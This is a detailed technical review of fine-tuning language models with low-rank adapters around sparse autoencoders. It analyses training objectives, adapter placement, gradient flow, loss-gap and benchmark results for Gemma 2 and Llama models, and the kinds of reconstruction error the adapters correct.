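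As the two distributions approach each other, both versions tend to the same value, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 / y_t$. The choice between them probably matters little for one good SAE, but it could matter more when several SAEs together have badly damaged the predictions.

Putting the original model's distribution first also ties the objective to the loss gap. If the original model had generated the text, the expected loss gap would equal $\text{KL}(y \,\|\, \hat{y})$. People wrote most of the text used in practice, so the two can differ, but lowering one usually lowers the other.

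### Where may the adapters go?

An adapter placed before the SAE changes the SAE's input. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active whenever its score passes a threshold, so the changed input can change the number of active latents (L0).

The toy JumpReLU SAE from earlier has latent directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with thresholds 0.5, 0.5 and 2.8. On the activation $(3, 0.2)$, only the first latent switches on, so the second entry is lost. If an adapter in an earlier layer learns to triple the second entry, the SAE receives $(3, 0.6)$, the first two latents switch on, and both entries are reconstructed. An adapter after the SAE can then divide the second entry by three and recover $(3, 0.2)$ exactly. The model's predictions now match the original's, but the code uses two latents instead of one.

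The KL loss doesn't penalize the number of active latents, so training doesn't discourage the adapters from activating more of them. Karvonen describes this as a way for adapters to "cheat". It would also spoil the comparison the method is meant to make, because a denser code usually reconstructs better anyway, so a smaller loss gap at a higher L0 may not be an improvement. One could add an L0 penalty to the loss, but that would bring back the difficulty of training through a threshold.

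Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by adapting only the layers after a JumpReLU SAE. The SAE then receives exactly the activations the original model produces, so on any given text the same latents switch on with the same strengths, and L0 can't change.

When adapters are placed only after the SAE, the layers they modify receive only the reconstruction. These layers can learn to correct a consistent distortion or infer a missing detail from other information in the latents, but they can't recover a detail that the latents don't reflect at all. Adapters before the SAE could change the activation so that the reconstruction keeps the detail. In Karvonen's comparison, placing adapters only after the SAE gave a much weaker result than fine-tuning the SAE itself.

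A TopK SAE keeps $k$ latents per token whatever its input, so adapters in layers before the SAE cannot make the code denser. Chen and colleagues can therefore put adapters in every layer, and they keep the TopK rule in force during training. The rule fixes how many latents are active but not which ones, so the adapted model may activate a latent on different tokens than before.

### What the gradient passes through

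When all the adapters come after the SAE, backpropagation stops at layer $\ell + 1$, because nothing below that layer is being trained. The gradient never reaches the SAE, so the flat threshold of a JumpReLU SAE doesn't interfere with training. This placement also saves compute, since layers 1 to $\ell$ produce the same activations in both passes and need to run only once.

When earlier layers have adapters too, the gradient has to go through the SAE to reach them. Let $T$ be the set of latents that TopK selects for a token, let $w_i$ be the encoder row for latent $i$, and let $d_i$ be its decoder direction. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, then the gradient with respect to the SAE's input is

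$$\sum_{i \in T} (d_i \cdot g)\, w_i.$$

Only selected latents appear in the sum. In the toy TopK SAE with $k = 1$, the SAE selects the first latent for the activation $(3, 1)$ and outputs $(3, 0)$. Suppose $g = (0.2, -0.5)$, so raising the second entry of the output would lower the loss. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers is $(0.2, 0)$. The $-0.5$ is lost because the selected latent cannot change the second entry of the output.

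The residual stream in Gemma-2-2B has 2304 dimensions, but with $k = 64$, each position's gradient lies in the span of only 64 encoder rows after passing back through the SAE. Different tokens select different latents, so across a batch the earlier adapters still receive gradients in many more directions. The gradient also treats the selection $T$ as fixed, so it doesn't account for what would happen if another latent replaced a selected one, although the selection does change as training shifts the activations.

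The same formula holds for a JumpReLU SAE, where $T$ is the set of latents above their thresholds. The gradient therefore does not directly push more latents to switch on. But if a latent crosses its threshold during training, it starts to carry gradient, and training can keep it on if it helps the predictions.

When every layer has adapters, the SAE's own weights should stay fixed, but gradients still have to flow through the SAE to reach the adapters before it. If the code wraps the SAE in a block that disables gradients, as is convenient when all adapters come after it, the earlier adapters will go untrained without raising an error.

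### Settings

Chen and colleagues used two main setups. In the first, they adapted Gemma 2 models around existing JumpReLU SAEs from the first Gemma Scope suite. In the second, they trained their own TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on layer 12 of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Karvonen later repeated the method for comparison, using a public TopK SAE with $k = 80$.

| Setup | Adapted layers | LoRA rank | Training tokens |
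|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAEs, Gemma-2-2B | after the SAE | 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 | 15 million |
| Own TopK SAE, Gemma-2-2B | all | 64 | 15 million |
| Own TopK SAE, Llama-3.2-1B | all | 64 | 100 million |
| Karvonen, Gemma-2-2B | all, or after the SAE | 16 | 25 million |

The Gemma Scope runs used 15 million random tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, with another million held out for testing. Training stopped before the adapters had finished converging. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that each SAE in the suite was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, so adapting the model took 0.1 to 0.4 percent as many. On Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues varied the SAE's sparsity, width and layer one at a time, at all five ranks. They also ran the method on the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models.

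A reader could start from Karvonen's settings. He trained for about 12,200 steps, with two sequences of 1,024 tokens per step and a learning rate that fell linearly from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero.

Chen and colleagues report training up to 3 percent of the parameters. That is consistent with using rank-64 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices in Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, which would add about 83 million parameters to the model's 2.6 billion. Rank-256 adapters on even half the layers would add about 6 percent, so the reported figure probably doesn't cover the highest rank.

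They use the same 3 percent to estimate that their method is $10^7$ times faster than earlier proposals to train a model and its SAEs together from scratch. They divide 6 trillion tokens, their figure for Gemma-2-2B's pretraining, by 15 million and then by 0.03. The pretraining figure is too high, since Google's technical report on Gemma 2 gives 2 trillion tokens. Dividing by 0.03 isn't justified either. Training fewer parameters saves memory and some of the backward pass, but every token still has to go through the whole model, here twice. With 2 trillion tokens, the ratio of tokens alone gives a speedup of about 130,000, so the method would still be much faster.

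### Training around several SAEs at once

When circuit analysis requires SAEs at several depths, Chen and colleagues insert all of them from the start of training and otherwise keep the procedure the same. The target is still the original model without SAEs, and the single loss is still computed from the final predictions. The loss has no term for matching the original model's activations between SAEs.

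Training adapters around each SAE separately and then combining them would probably work less well than training with all the SAEs inserted at once. The adapters for a late SAE would learn to correct its errors on clean activations, but in the combined model, that SAE would receive activations already distorted by earlier SAEs.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and the public Llama Scope SAEs, each with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 SAEs, spaced as evenly as possible. The three SAEs were at layers 10, 20 and 30, and the fifteen were at every second layer from 2 to 30. Each run again used 15 million tokens.

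These are TopK SAEs, and the choice matters more here than with a single SAE because any adapter between two SAEs changes the input of the second. With JumpReLU SAEs, the rule for preserving L0 would allow adapters only after the last SAE, which leaves almost nothing to train if that SAE is at layer 30. TopK allows adapters in every gap between SAEs. The gradient for the earliest layers then has to pass through every SAE, and each lets through only the directions of its selected latents.

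### Why imitate the model and not the text?

Ordinary fine-tuning would train the adapters to predict the actual next token. This would also lower the loss with the SAE inserted, and it would take less compute because the original model would not need to run. But nothing in this objective limits the adapters to restoring the original model's behaviour.

In the earlier example, the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.50, and inserting the SAE cuts this to 0.40. The KL loss reaches its minimum when the whole distribution is back where it was, with the correct token at 0.50. Training on the text might raise that probability to 0.60, because the adapters have learned more about this kind of text. The loss gap would then be $-0.182$ nats, and by the usual measure the repair would have closed 182 percent of the gap. But the predictions would still not match the original model's,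 because the correct token's probability would now be too high instead of too low.

If the original model gives a wrong date a probability of 0.7, KL training trains the adapted model to do the same, while training on correct text trains it to give the right date. A researcher who wants to know why the original gets the date wrong needs the adapted model to make the same mistake.

Fine-tuning can also combine fidelity to the original model with fidelity to the training text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), which fine-tunes language models for an unrelated purpose, sets the balance with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each step uses the KL term with probability $\lambda$ and trains on the text otherwise. Chen and colleagues train on the KL divergence alone, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. This seems clearly right for a method that claims to preserve the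 model under study, since any weight on the text would make it harder to distinguish repairing the model from improving it.

Even then, the objective supports only a limited claim of faithfulness. The loss compares predictions with the SAE in place, so it doesn't constrain what the adapted model does if someone removes the SAE but keeps the adapters, which would then correct for an error that is no longer there. The loss is also an average over the training text, so behaviours that are rare in the Pile have little influence on it.

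*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of how an average can mislead. It compares two ways of training SAEs for GPT-2 without changing the language model. On ordinary web text, the new SAEs met a requirement that their KL divergence from the original model be at most 1 percent worse than that of standard SAEs. But accuracy fell on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Someone who adapts a model to study one behaviour should therefore measure the divergence on prompts that elicit that behaviour, and could reasonably add such prompts to the training text.

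## How much of the lost performance does the fine-tuning restore?

Chen and colleagues inserted a single SAE into a Gemma 2 model and found that fine-tuning with adapters closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap. The remaining gap was 0.01 to 0.17 nats, depending on the SAE. With several SAEs inserted, the adapters removed far more loss, but the model also ended up further from the original. On two multiple-choice tests, fine-tuning restored roughly a third of the points lost when the SAE was inserted.

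### One SAE in Gemma 2

At a remaining gap of 0.01 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1 percent less probability than the original does, as a geometric average over tokens. At 0.17 nats, it gives 16 percent less.

The larger figure, 0.17 nats, is easier to judge when converted to pretraining compute. If the original loss is 2.5 nats, which is about right for Gemma-2-2B, and loss falls as compute to the power $-0.05$, as in the earlier illustration, then a model that is 0.17 nats worse is equivalent to one trained with about 27 percent of the compute. Before fine-tuning, the gap for that SAE must have been between 0.24 and 0.38 nats, equivalent to 16 to 6 percent of the compute. On this scale, the adapters improve the model substantially but still leave it much worse than the original.

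Chen and colleagues varied three properties of the SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and L0 had the largest effect on how much of the lost performance fine-tuning restored. To test L0, they kept the SAE at layer 12 with about 16,000 latents and changed only its sparsity. Fine-tuning restored the largest share when L0 was low, though it still helped at an L0 of several hundred. This is useful because the sparsest codes usually reduce performance the most.

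Fine-tuning can also let researchers use a sparser SAE. Suppose one SAE has an L0 of 100 and a gap of 0.07 nats, and a sparser one has an L0 of 40 and a gap of 0.12 nats. A researcher who can tolerate a gap of at most 0.07 nats has to use the denser SAE. If fine-tuning closes 45 percent of the sparser SAE's gap, 0.066 nats remain, which is within that limit. The comparison is fair because fine-tuning leaves the L0 of the Gemma Scope SAEs unchanged.

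Width and layer made less difference. At an L0 of 68, fine-tuning closed a slightly larger share of the gap for the narrowest SAEs than for wider ones. The share was also a little higher at layer 9 than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that middle layers hold richer representations, which an SAE may struggle to reconstruct, but they don't put much weight on the pattern. They compared layers from about 6 to 18, out of 26, so they didn't test either end of the model, and results there could well differ. He and colleagues found that the damage from an SAE in Qwen3 changed sharply within the first few layers, and an SAE near the end leaves few layers to adapt.

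Higher-rank adapters reliably left a smaller gap. But if the range of 30 to 55 percent covers all five ranks, as the wording implies, then going from rank 1 to rank 256 multiplied the number of trained parameters by 256 and gained at most 25 percentage points. Much of the repair seems to need few trained parameters, since a rank-1 adapter on the layers after the SAE adds fewer than a million to a model with 2.6 billion.

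### Why do larger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using SAEs of the same width with an L0 as close to 70 as possible. The improvement grew with model size, in nats and as a share of the gap. They call this extremely promising, and it would be if the trend holds, since the models people most want to understand are large.

They suggest this is because the larger models had a larger gap to begin with, and they give the same explanation for low L0 and low width. A larger gap explains the larger improvement in nats. If fine-tuning always closed 40 percent of the gap, it would remove 0.02 nats from a gap of 0.05 and 0.08 nats from a gap of 0.20. But for the share of the gap closed to rise as well, the extra damage in larger models has to be easier to repair than the rest, and the size of the gap alone doesn't explain why it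 would be.

One possible reason is the position of the SAE. By default, Chen and colleagues place it after layer 12, which is about halfway through Gemma-2-2B but less than a third of the way through the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. If they kept this default, the 9B model had adapters in about twice as many layers. Another possible reason is that a fixed L0 and width restrict a larger model more, since its residual stream has more dimensions, and later layers can easily recover part of what the SAE then loses. The trend is based on only three models, all from one family, so it may not continue.

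### TopK SAEs with adapters in every layer

Chen and colleagues give the original models' losses for the SAEs they trained themselves, so the remaining gap is easier to see. Gemma-2-2B has a loss of 2.476 nats. Inserting the fully trained TopK SAE raised the loss to about 2.60, and fine-tuning lowered it to about 2.55, which closed between 35 and 40 percent of the gap and left about 0.07 nats.

Llama-3.2-1B did worse. Its original loss is 2.548, and the best adapted version reached about 2.70, leaving a gap of about 0.15 nats even after training on 100 million tokens. Both models had adapters before and after the SAE, which should help, but the share of the gap closed on Gemma-2-2B was no higher than in many of the runs with adapters only after the SAE. This comparison is loose because the SAEs differ in type and training.

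### Several SAEs at once

The largest improvements were in Llama-3.1-8B with several SAEs inserted together. Chen and colleagues plot the original model's loss without giving the number, but it is almost certainly below 2.25 nats, the loss of the adapted model with one SAE. Subtracting 2.25 from each adapted model's loss therefore gives a minimum for its remaining gap from the original.

| SAEs inserted | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after | Remaining gap, at least |
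|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 | unknown |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 | 3.53 |

With three SAEs, the adapted model predicts text better than the unadapted model does with one. With seven, the unadapted model is useless. Adaptation lowers its loss by 5.05 nats, but it still performs poorly. A remaining gap of 0.53 nats means that the adapted model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, at least 41 percent less probability than the original model does.

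The true distances are probably larger. In the Gemma Scope runs, fine-tuning closed at most 55 percent of the gap. If it closed the same share for the single SAE here, the original loss would be 1.96 nats, and the adapted model would be 0.49 nats above the original with three SAEs and 0.82 with seven. This is a rough guess because the Gemma Scope runs used different models and SAEs.

The percentages make the results look better than they are. With seven SAEs, fine-tuning closed up to 90 percent of the gap, far more than with one, but it started from a model that had almost stopped working. Guessing uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8 nats, and the unadapted model with fifteen SAEs was not much better at 11.00. When the starting loss is that high, even a weak repair closes most of the gap. The fraction of loss recovered is misleading for the same reason.

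Five SAEs did more damage than seven, both before and after fine-tuning, and the paper does not explain why. The five were at layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. The runs with ten and fifteen SAEs included all of these layers and also started near 10 nats or above. The run with seven used every fourth layer from 4 to 28, which left out 6, 18 and 30. The three-SAE run included layer 30 but started at only 3.55 nats. This suggests that the SAEs at layers 6 and 18, or some combination that includes them, caused much of the damage. This would be easy to test, and it matters to anyone planning a circuit analysis, because moving one SAE might help more than removing two.

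Using three SAEs in an 8-billion-parameter model looks workable for circuit analysis without error nodes, but using fifteen does not. With three, most layers would have no SAE, so a circuit would connect latents at layers 10, 20 and 30 and treat all the computation between one SAE and the next as a single step.

### MMLU and HellaSwag

A lower loss on ordinary text does not necessarily mean that the model is more capable, so Chen and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks on the three Gemma 2 models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Each question in both benchmarks has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

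The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the gain from the adapters with the SAE in place, divided by the drop the SAE caused in the original model.

| Model and test | Original | With SAE | SAE and adapters | Adapters, no SAE | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 31% |
| 2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 29% |
| 9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.8 | 26% |
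| 9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 45% |
| 27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 33% |
| 27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 65.5 | 40% |

Fine-tuning restores 26 to 45 percent of the lost performance, a little less than the 30 to 55 percent it recovers of the loss gap. Inserting the SAE lowers Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score by 5.1 points, a fifth of its margin above guessing. After fine-tuning, the score is still 3.5 points below the original.

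Chen and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.4 points for each MMLU score and 0.5 for each HellaSwag score. The difference between two scores with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, or about 0.57 on MMLU and 0.71 on HellaSwag. Chance alone seldom produces a difference of more than twice its standard error, but it could account for gains below about 1.1 points on MMLU or 1.4 on HellaSwag.

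Three of the six gains pass the test: MMLU on the 2B and 9B models and HellaSwag on the 27B model. The other two HellaSwag gains fall just short. The MMLU gain on the 27B model, 0.4 points, is well within the noise, so the 33 percent in that row is unreliable. The test is somewhat too strict, because both versions of a model answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes their difference less noisy than the formula assumes. Scores also rose in all six cases, so the adapters very probably help, but the exact shares recovered are uncertain. For MMLU on the 2B model, a range of two standard errors either side of the 1.6-point gain puts the share recovered between about 9 and 54 percent.

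### Are general capabilities unharmed?

Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to its SAE does not harm its general capabilities, and that the adapted version often scores higher. In their lay summary, they describe the method as making a model use interpretable concepts more faithfully without sacrificing its capabilities. They base this on comparing the model with and without adapters, once with the SAE in both versions and once with it in neither. The table shows that the adapted model with the SAE still performs worse than the original model without it.

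With the SAE inserted, the exceptions are on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three of the scores (BLEU, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2) depend on how many words and phrases the model's answer shares with reference answers. On the 27B model, the adapters lowered all three:

| TruthfulQA score, 27B | Original | With SAE | SAE and adapters | Adapters, no SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
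| BLEU | 41.1 | 40.9 | 38.9 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-1 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| ROUGE-2 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 35.3 | 37.1 |

MMLU improved with fine-tuning, but three other scores fell by 1.8 to 2.7 points. Each of the three has a standard error of 1.7, so only a difference of nearly 5 points would be distinguishable from noise. They also all measure overlap with reference answers, so they don't count as three separate pieces of evidence. The SAE had hardly changed these scores, so the adapters had almost nothing to restore.

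The adapters' improvements on TruthfulQA are also within the noise, including the rise in ROUGE-2 from 33.4 to 36.4 on the 9B model with the SAE inserted. None of the differences the adapters made on this benchmark, up or down, reaches two standard errors. The benchmark is too small to support or refute the claim that adapted models often do better.

With the SAE removed, the 9B model's MMLU score falls from 70.0 to 68.8 after fine-tuning. This drop is just over two standard errors and is the clearest change in either direction among the scores without the SAE. But Chen and colleagues report 36 comparisons between adapted and unadapted models, so one change of this size could easily arise by chance. If the drop is ignored for that reason, the smaller gains without the SAE, such as the 2B model's rise from 49.3 to 50.0, should be ignored too.

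With the SAE removed, the adapters changed the MMLU and HellaSwag scores by at most 1.2 points. Any overcorrection therefore doesn't badly disrupt the model when it runs on its own activations, at least on questions like these. The adapters could still cause small losses in ability or harm skills that neither test measures.

### Longer training, longer outputs and newer models

The adapters in the Gemma Scope runs had not converged, so longer training would probably recover more of the lost performance, though nobody knows how much. It won't recover all of it, because adapters placed after the SAE can't restore details missing from the latents.

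None of the benchmarks involves long outputs. Multiple-choice tests only require the model to score a few given options, and TruthfulQA answers are usually about a sentence long. In longer outputs, each token depends on the tokens the model has already written, so small differences accumulate. KL divergence adds up over a text, so if the adapted model differs from the original by an average of 0.05 nats per token on text that the original writes, their distributions over 1,000-token answers differ by 50 nats. The two models will often write different answers, though these may be equally good. Chen and colleagues also ran no agentic tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug, where a model takes many steps towards a goal and one wrong step can ruin the later ones. Anyone studying a multi-step behaviour in an adapted model would first have to check that the model still shows it.

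The scaling results, the runs with several SAEs and the benchmark scores all come from one research group. Karvonen ran the method on one SAE in Gemma-2-2B to compare it with his own, but there is no known independent replication of the wider results. The closest recent work, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), instead uses adapters to connect several language models, including Llama, Qwen3 and OLMo, to a common activation space with a single TopK SAE. It measures how much the loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and reports modestly worse results than training a separate SAE for each model. But its scale gives a perfect score to anything that matches an ordinary SAE, so it doesn't address the performance lost by using an ordinary SAE.

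The models in these experiments date from 2024, and there are no known results for the method on models from 2025 or 2026. Suitable SAEs do exist for Gemma 3. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists the three sparsity levels in Gemma Scope 2, with target L0 ranges of roughly 10 to 20, 30 to 60 and 60 to 150. The sparsest level, which is available at every layer, would be a good starting point, because fine-tuning closed the largest share of the gap at low L0 in Gemma 2. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use JumpReLU, so the adapters would have to come after them.

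The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* use TopK and cover every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which makes them better suited to testing several SAEs at once. Some of these models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. A distorted activation could send a token to the wrong MLPs, which can't happen in the models Chen and colleagues adapted.

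## What kind of error does the fine-tuning correct?

An SAE can damage a model's predictions in two ways. Its latents may leave out information that the original model uses, or they may keep the information in a form that the later layers process poorly because those layers were trained on the original activations. Adapters placed after the SAE can fix only the second problem. In Gemma 2, such adapters closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap, so at least roughly that share of the gap came from the second problem.

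### Lost information and mismatch

Let $Z$ be the latents' activations at the current token and at every earlier one. With the SAE inserted, everything the later layers compute depends on $Z$ alone, so the model's prediction is some function $q(Z)$. The original prediction $p$ depends on the full activations. Different contexts can share the same $Z$ and still have different original predictions, so let $\bar p(Z)$ be the average of $p$ over all contexts that share it. Then the expected KL divergence splits exactly in two:

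$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

The first term doesn't contain $q$, so no change to the layers after the SAE can reduce it. The second term falls to zero if the later layers predict $\bar p(Z)$, the best possible prediction from the latents. Low-rank adapters with a short training run usually won't reduce it that far, so the remaining gap is all of the lost information plus some of the mismatch. Adapters before a TopK SAE change $Z$ itself, so they can reduce both terms.

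Take an activation with two features, A and B, along perpendicular directions. Whenever A should have the value 5, the reconstruction gives it 4. If $a$ is A's direction, with length 1, and $W$ is a weight matrix in the next layer, the repair is

$$W \;\to\; W + 0.25\,(Wa)\,a^\top,$$

which multiplies A's contribution by 1.25 and leaves B alone. The correction has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA adapter can represent it.

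B has no latent. Suppose B is present in half of the contexts that share a given $Z$, and that the original model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent (with "is" as the only alternative). Without adapters, the later layers predict as if B were always absent. The KL divergence is then 1.758 nats when B is present and zero when it is absent, or 0.879 on average. The best prediction from the latents is always 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0.368 nats. So 0.511 nats of the average divergence is mismatch, and fine-tuning can remove it without recovering whether B is present in any particular context.

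This repair worsens the half of contexts where B is absent, raising their divergence from zero to 0.368 nats. If another latent matches B 90 percent of the time, adapters can use it as a cue, and the average divergence falls to 0.146 nats. But in the 10 percent of contexts where the cue is wrong, the divergence is 1.24 nats.

### What changes in the adapted model?

Chen and colleagues trained adapters on one layer at a time in Gemma-2-2B. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88 percent of the loss reduction from adapting all the later layers, and the benefit was smaller for layers further from the SAE. This makes sense because the next layer can add a correction to the residual stream that every later layer can use, while an adapter further on acts only after the layers in between have already processed the uncorrected reconstruction.

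Adapting only the next layer achieves 88 percent of the improvement from adapting every later layer, so the repair doesn't depend on many layers each compensating in their own way. If adapting every later layer closes 45 percent of the gap, the next layer alone closes about 40 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be reasonably simple. But a transformer layer has attention as well as an MLP, so a single adapted layer could combine many corrections and use information from earlier tokens.

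They also compared the loss token by token. The loss increased on 37 percent of tokens, and most changes in either direction were between 0.01 and 1 nats. The analysis shows that most of the total improvement comes from small decreases spread over many tokens, which differs from the introduction's claim that the adapters help most on tokens with a low loss.

Even a perfect repair would raise the loss on some tokens, so the 37 percent is not necessarily a result of the kind of guessing about missing features seen with B. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, and inserting the SAE raises it to 0.4. Restoring the original prediction then adds 0.288 nats to the loss. The KL divergence at each token would distinguish the two cases, since a perfect repair never increases it and a wrong guess does, but Chen and colleagues report only the loss.

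Over 500,000 tokens, the activations after the SAE moved only slightly closer to the original model's, while the loss gap fell much more. The adapters seem to correct the part of the difference that matters for prediction and leave most of the rest in place.

### Is there one shared, easily corrected error?

Karvonen tried even simpler repairs on the TopK SAE in Gemma-2-2B that he also used to test LoRA. He left both the SAE and the language model fixed and put a small trainable correction between them:

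$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices, as in LoRA. This gave about 60 percent of the improvement that he got from fine-tuning the SAE itself. A small MLP in the same place did about as well, so allowing the correction to be nonlinear seems to have gained little. Neither repair changes which latents are active or how strongly, so both can only reduce mismatch.

In another experiment he trained low-rank corrections to the SAE's own weights. Rank 2 was enough for more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. A rank-2 change to the decoder can alter the reconstruction along only two directions, out of 2304. (The encoder changed too, so some of the gain may have come from a different choice of latents.)

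Karvonen then fine-tuned the SAE before adding the linear correction or the MLP. Either addition gave minimal further improvement. He infers from this that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected source of error, which any of several methods can remove.

The rank-2 result is good evidence that much of the repair is simple. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The linear correction turns the reconstruction into

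$$y = (I + UV)(W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}),$$

which is just an SAE with a different decoder matrix and offset. Fine-tuning the whole SAE could already have found that decoder. Whether the SAE had one error or fifty, a linear correction added afterwards would have little left to do. The MLP is a fairer test, since no decoder can imitate it, and it too added little. But Karvonen's abstract also counts LoRA adapters on the language model among the methods whose gains don't add up, while the sequential experiment he describes covers only the linear correction and the MLP. Nor does he report checking whether the methods improve the same tokens, which they should if they all remove the same error.

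These small corrections can't achieve about 40 percent of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE. Some of that remainder probably comes from changing the latents' activations, which would explain why LoRA in all layers nearly matched SAE fine-tuning while LoRA after the SAE fell well short. But fine-tuning the SAE can also adjust tens of thousands of decoder directions separately, which reduces mismatch. Training only the decoder would show how much each change contributes.

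### What can a linear correction fix?

Squared-error training should already have removed any error that a linear correction could reduce. When training has brought the decoder to its minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to each decoder direction is zero, which means that $\mathbb{E}[z_i\, e] = 0$ for every latent $i$, where $e$ is the error vector. The offset likewise makes the average error zero. No linear function of the reconstruction can then predict any of the error, and for any matrix $M$,

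$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - (\hat{x} + M\hat{x}) \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M\hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

A linear correction therefore moves the reconstruction *further* from the original activation on average. Yet Karvonen's improved the predictions.

This can happen because squared error counts every token equally, while the same error may ruin the prediction at one token and have no effect at another. Suppose a latent has activation 1 on two equally common kinds of token, where the right amount to add along its direction is 4 and 6 respectively. The decoder minimizes squared error by adding 5, which gives a squared error of 1 on each. If predictions depend on this direction only for tokens of the second kind, it would be better to add 6 every time. A correction that multiplies by 1.2 does this, doubling the average squared error to 2 but removing the damage to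 the predictions.

The easily corrected error, then, comes mostly from training on the wrong objective. This is consistent with another of Karvonen's results, in which fine-tuning an SAE on KL divergence alone reached practically the same loss as training on both objectives, but with a much worse squared error. The argument assumes a fully trained decoder. Real SAEs are not quite fully trained, so part of the gain may come simply from further training.

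### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is a consistent underestimate of a feature's strength, such as reconstructing it as 4 instead of 5 on every token. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured it in Pythia-70M by dividing the length of the SAE's output by the length of its input. They froze the SAE, gave each latent its own scaling factor, and trained only those factors, without the sparsity penalty. This reduced the shrinkage, as did training only the decoder. Training the encoder made many more latents active, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code.

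This kind of shrinkage can't explain much of the error that Chen and colleagues or Karvonen repaired. Their main SAEs used TopK or JumpReLU, without the L1 penalty that causes shrinkage, and squared-error training would remove a consistent error of a factor of 4 to 5. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the original activations, but this doesn't require shrinkage, because a reconstruction that leaves something out is shorter even when every latent is right. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, a 10 percent shortfall in length corresponds to an error with $1 - 0.9^2 = 19$ percent of the activation's squared length.

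A uniform loss of length also does little harm. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, rescaled original activations in GPT-2 small to the length of their reconstructions, and the KL divergence was almost zero. Rescaling the reconstructions to the original length made the predictions slightly worse. GPT-2's layers normalise the residual stream before they use it, which cancels most of the effect of a uniform change in length.

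These controls don't rule out uneven shrinkage, where some latents shrink more than others, because that also changes the direction of the reconstruction. But the rank-2 result makes uneven shrinkage unlikely to be the main cause, because rescaling thousands of latents by different factors generally requires a correction of much higher rank.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Gurnee's main experiment compared each SAE reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. On GPT-2's residual stream, the reconstruction raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors. This would support Karvonen's argument, because later layers can learn to undo a systematic error but not random noise.

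Some reconstructions were about as harmful as a random vector and others were far worse. Gurnee found no obvious pattern in the tokens with the largest differences. A clear difference remained when he replaced the activation at only a single token, so errors compounding across tokens weren't the cause.

He also noted that his comparison may be flawed because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If a model used only 500 dimensions of a 1000-dimensional space, a random vector would have about half of its squared length in dimensions where it has no effect, whereas an SAE's error might lie mostly in the dimensions the model uses.

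Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with a better baseline. They generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and moved the activation along the difference between them. Against this baseline, SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful, although the comparison varied considerably between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also finds that the model is more sensitive to movements towards real activations than in random directions.

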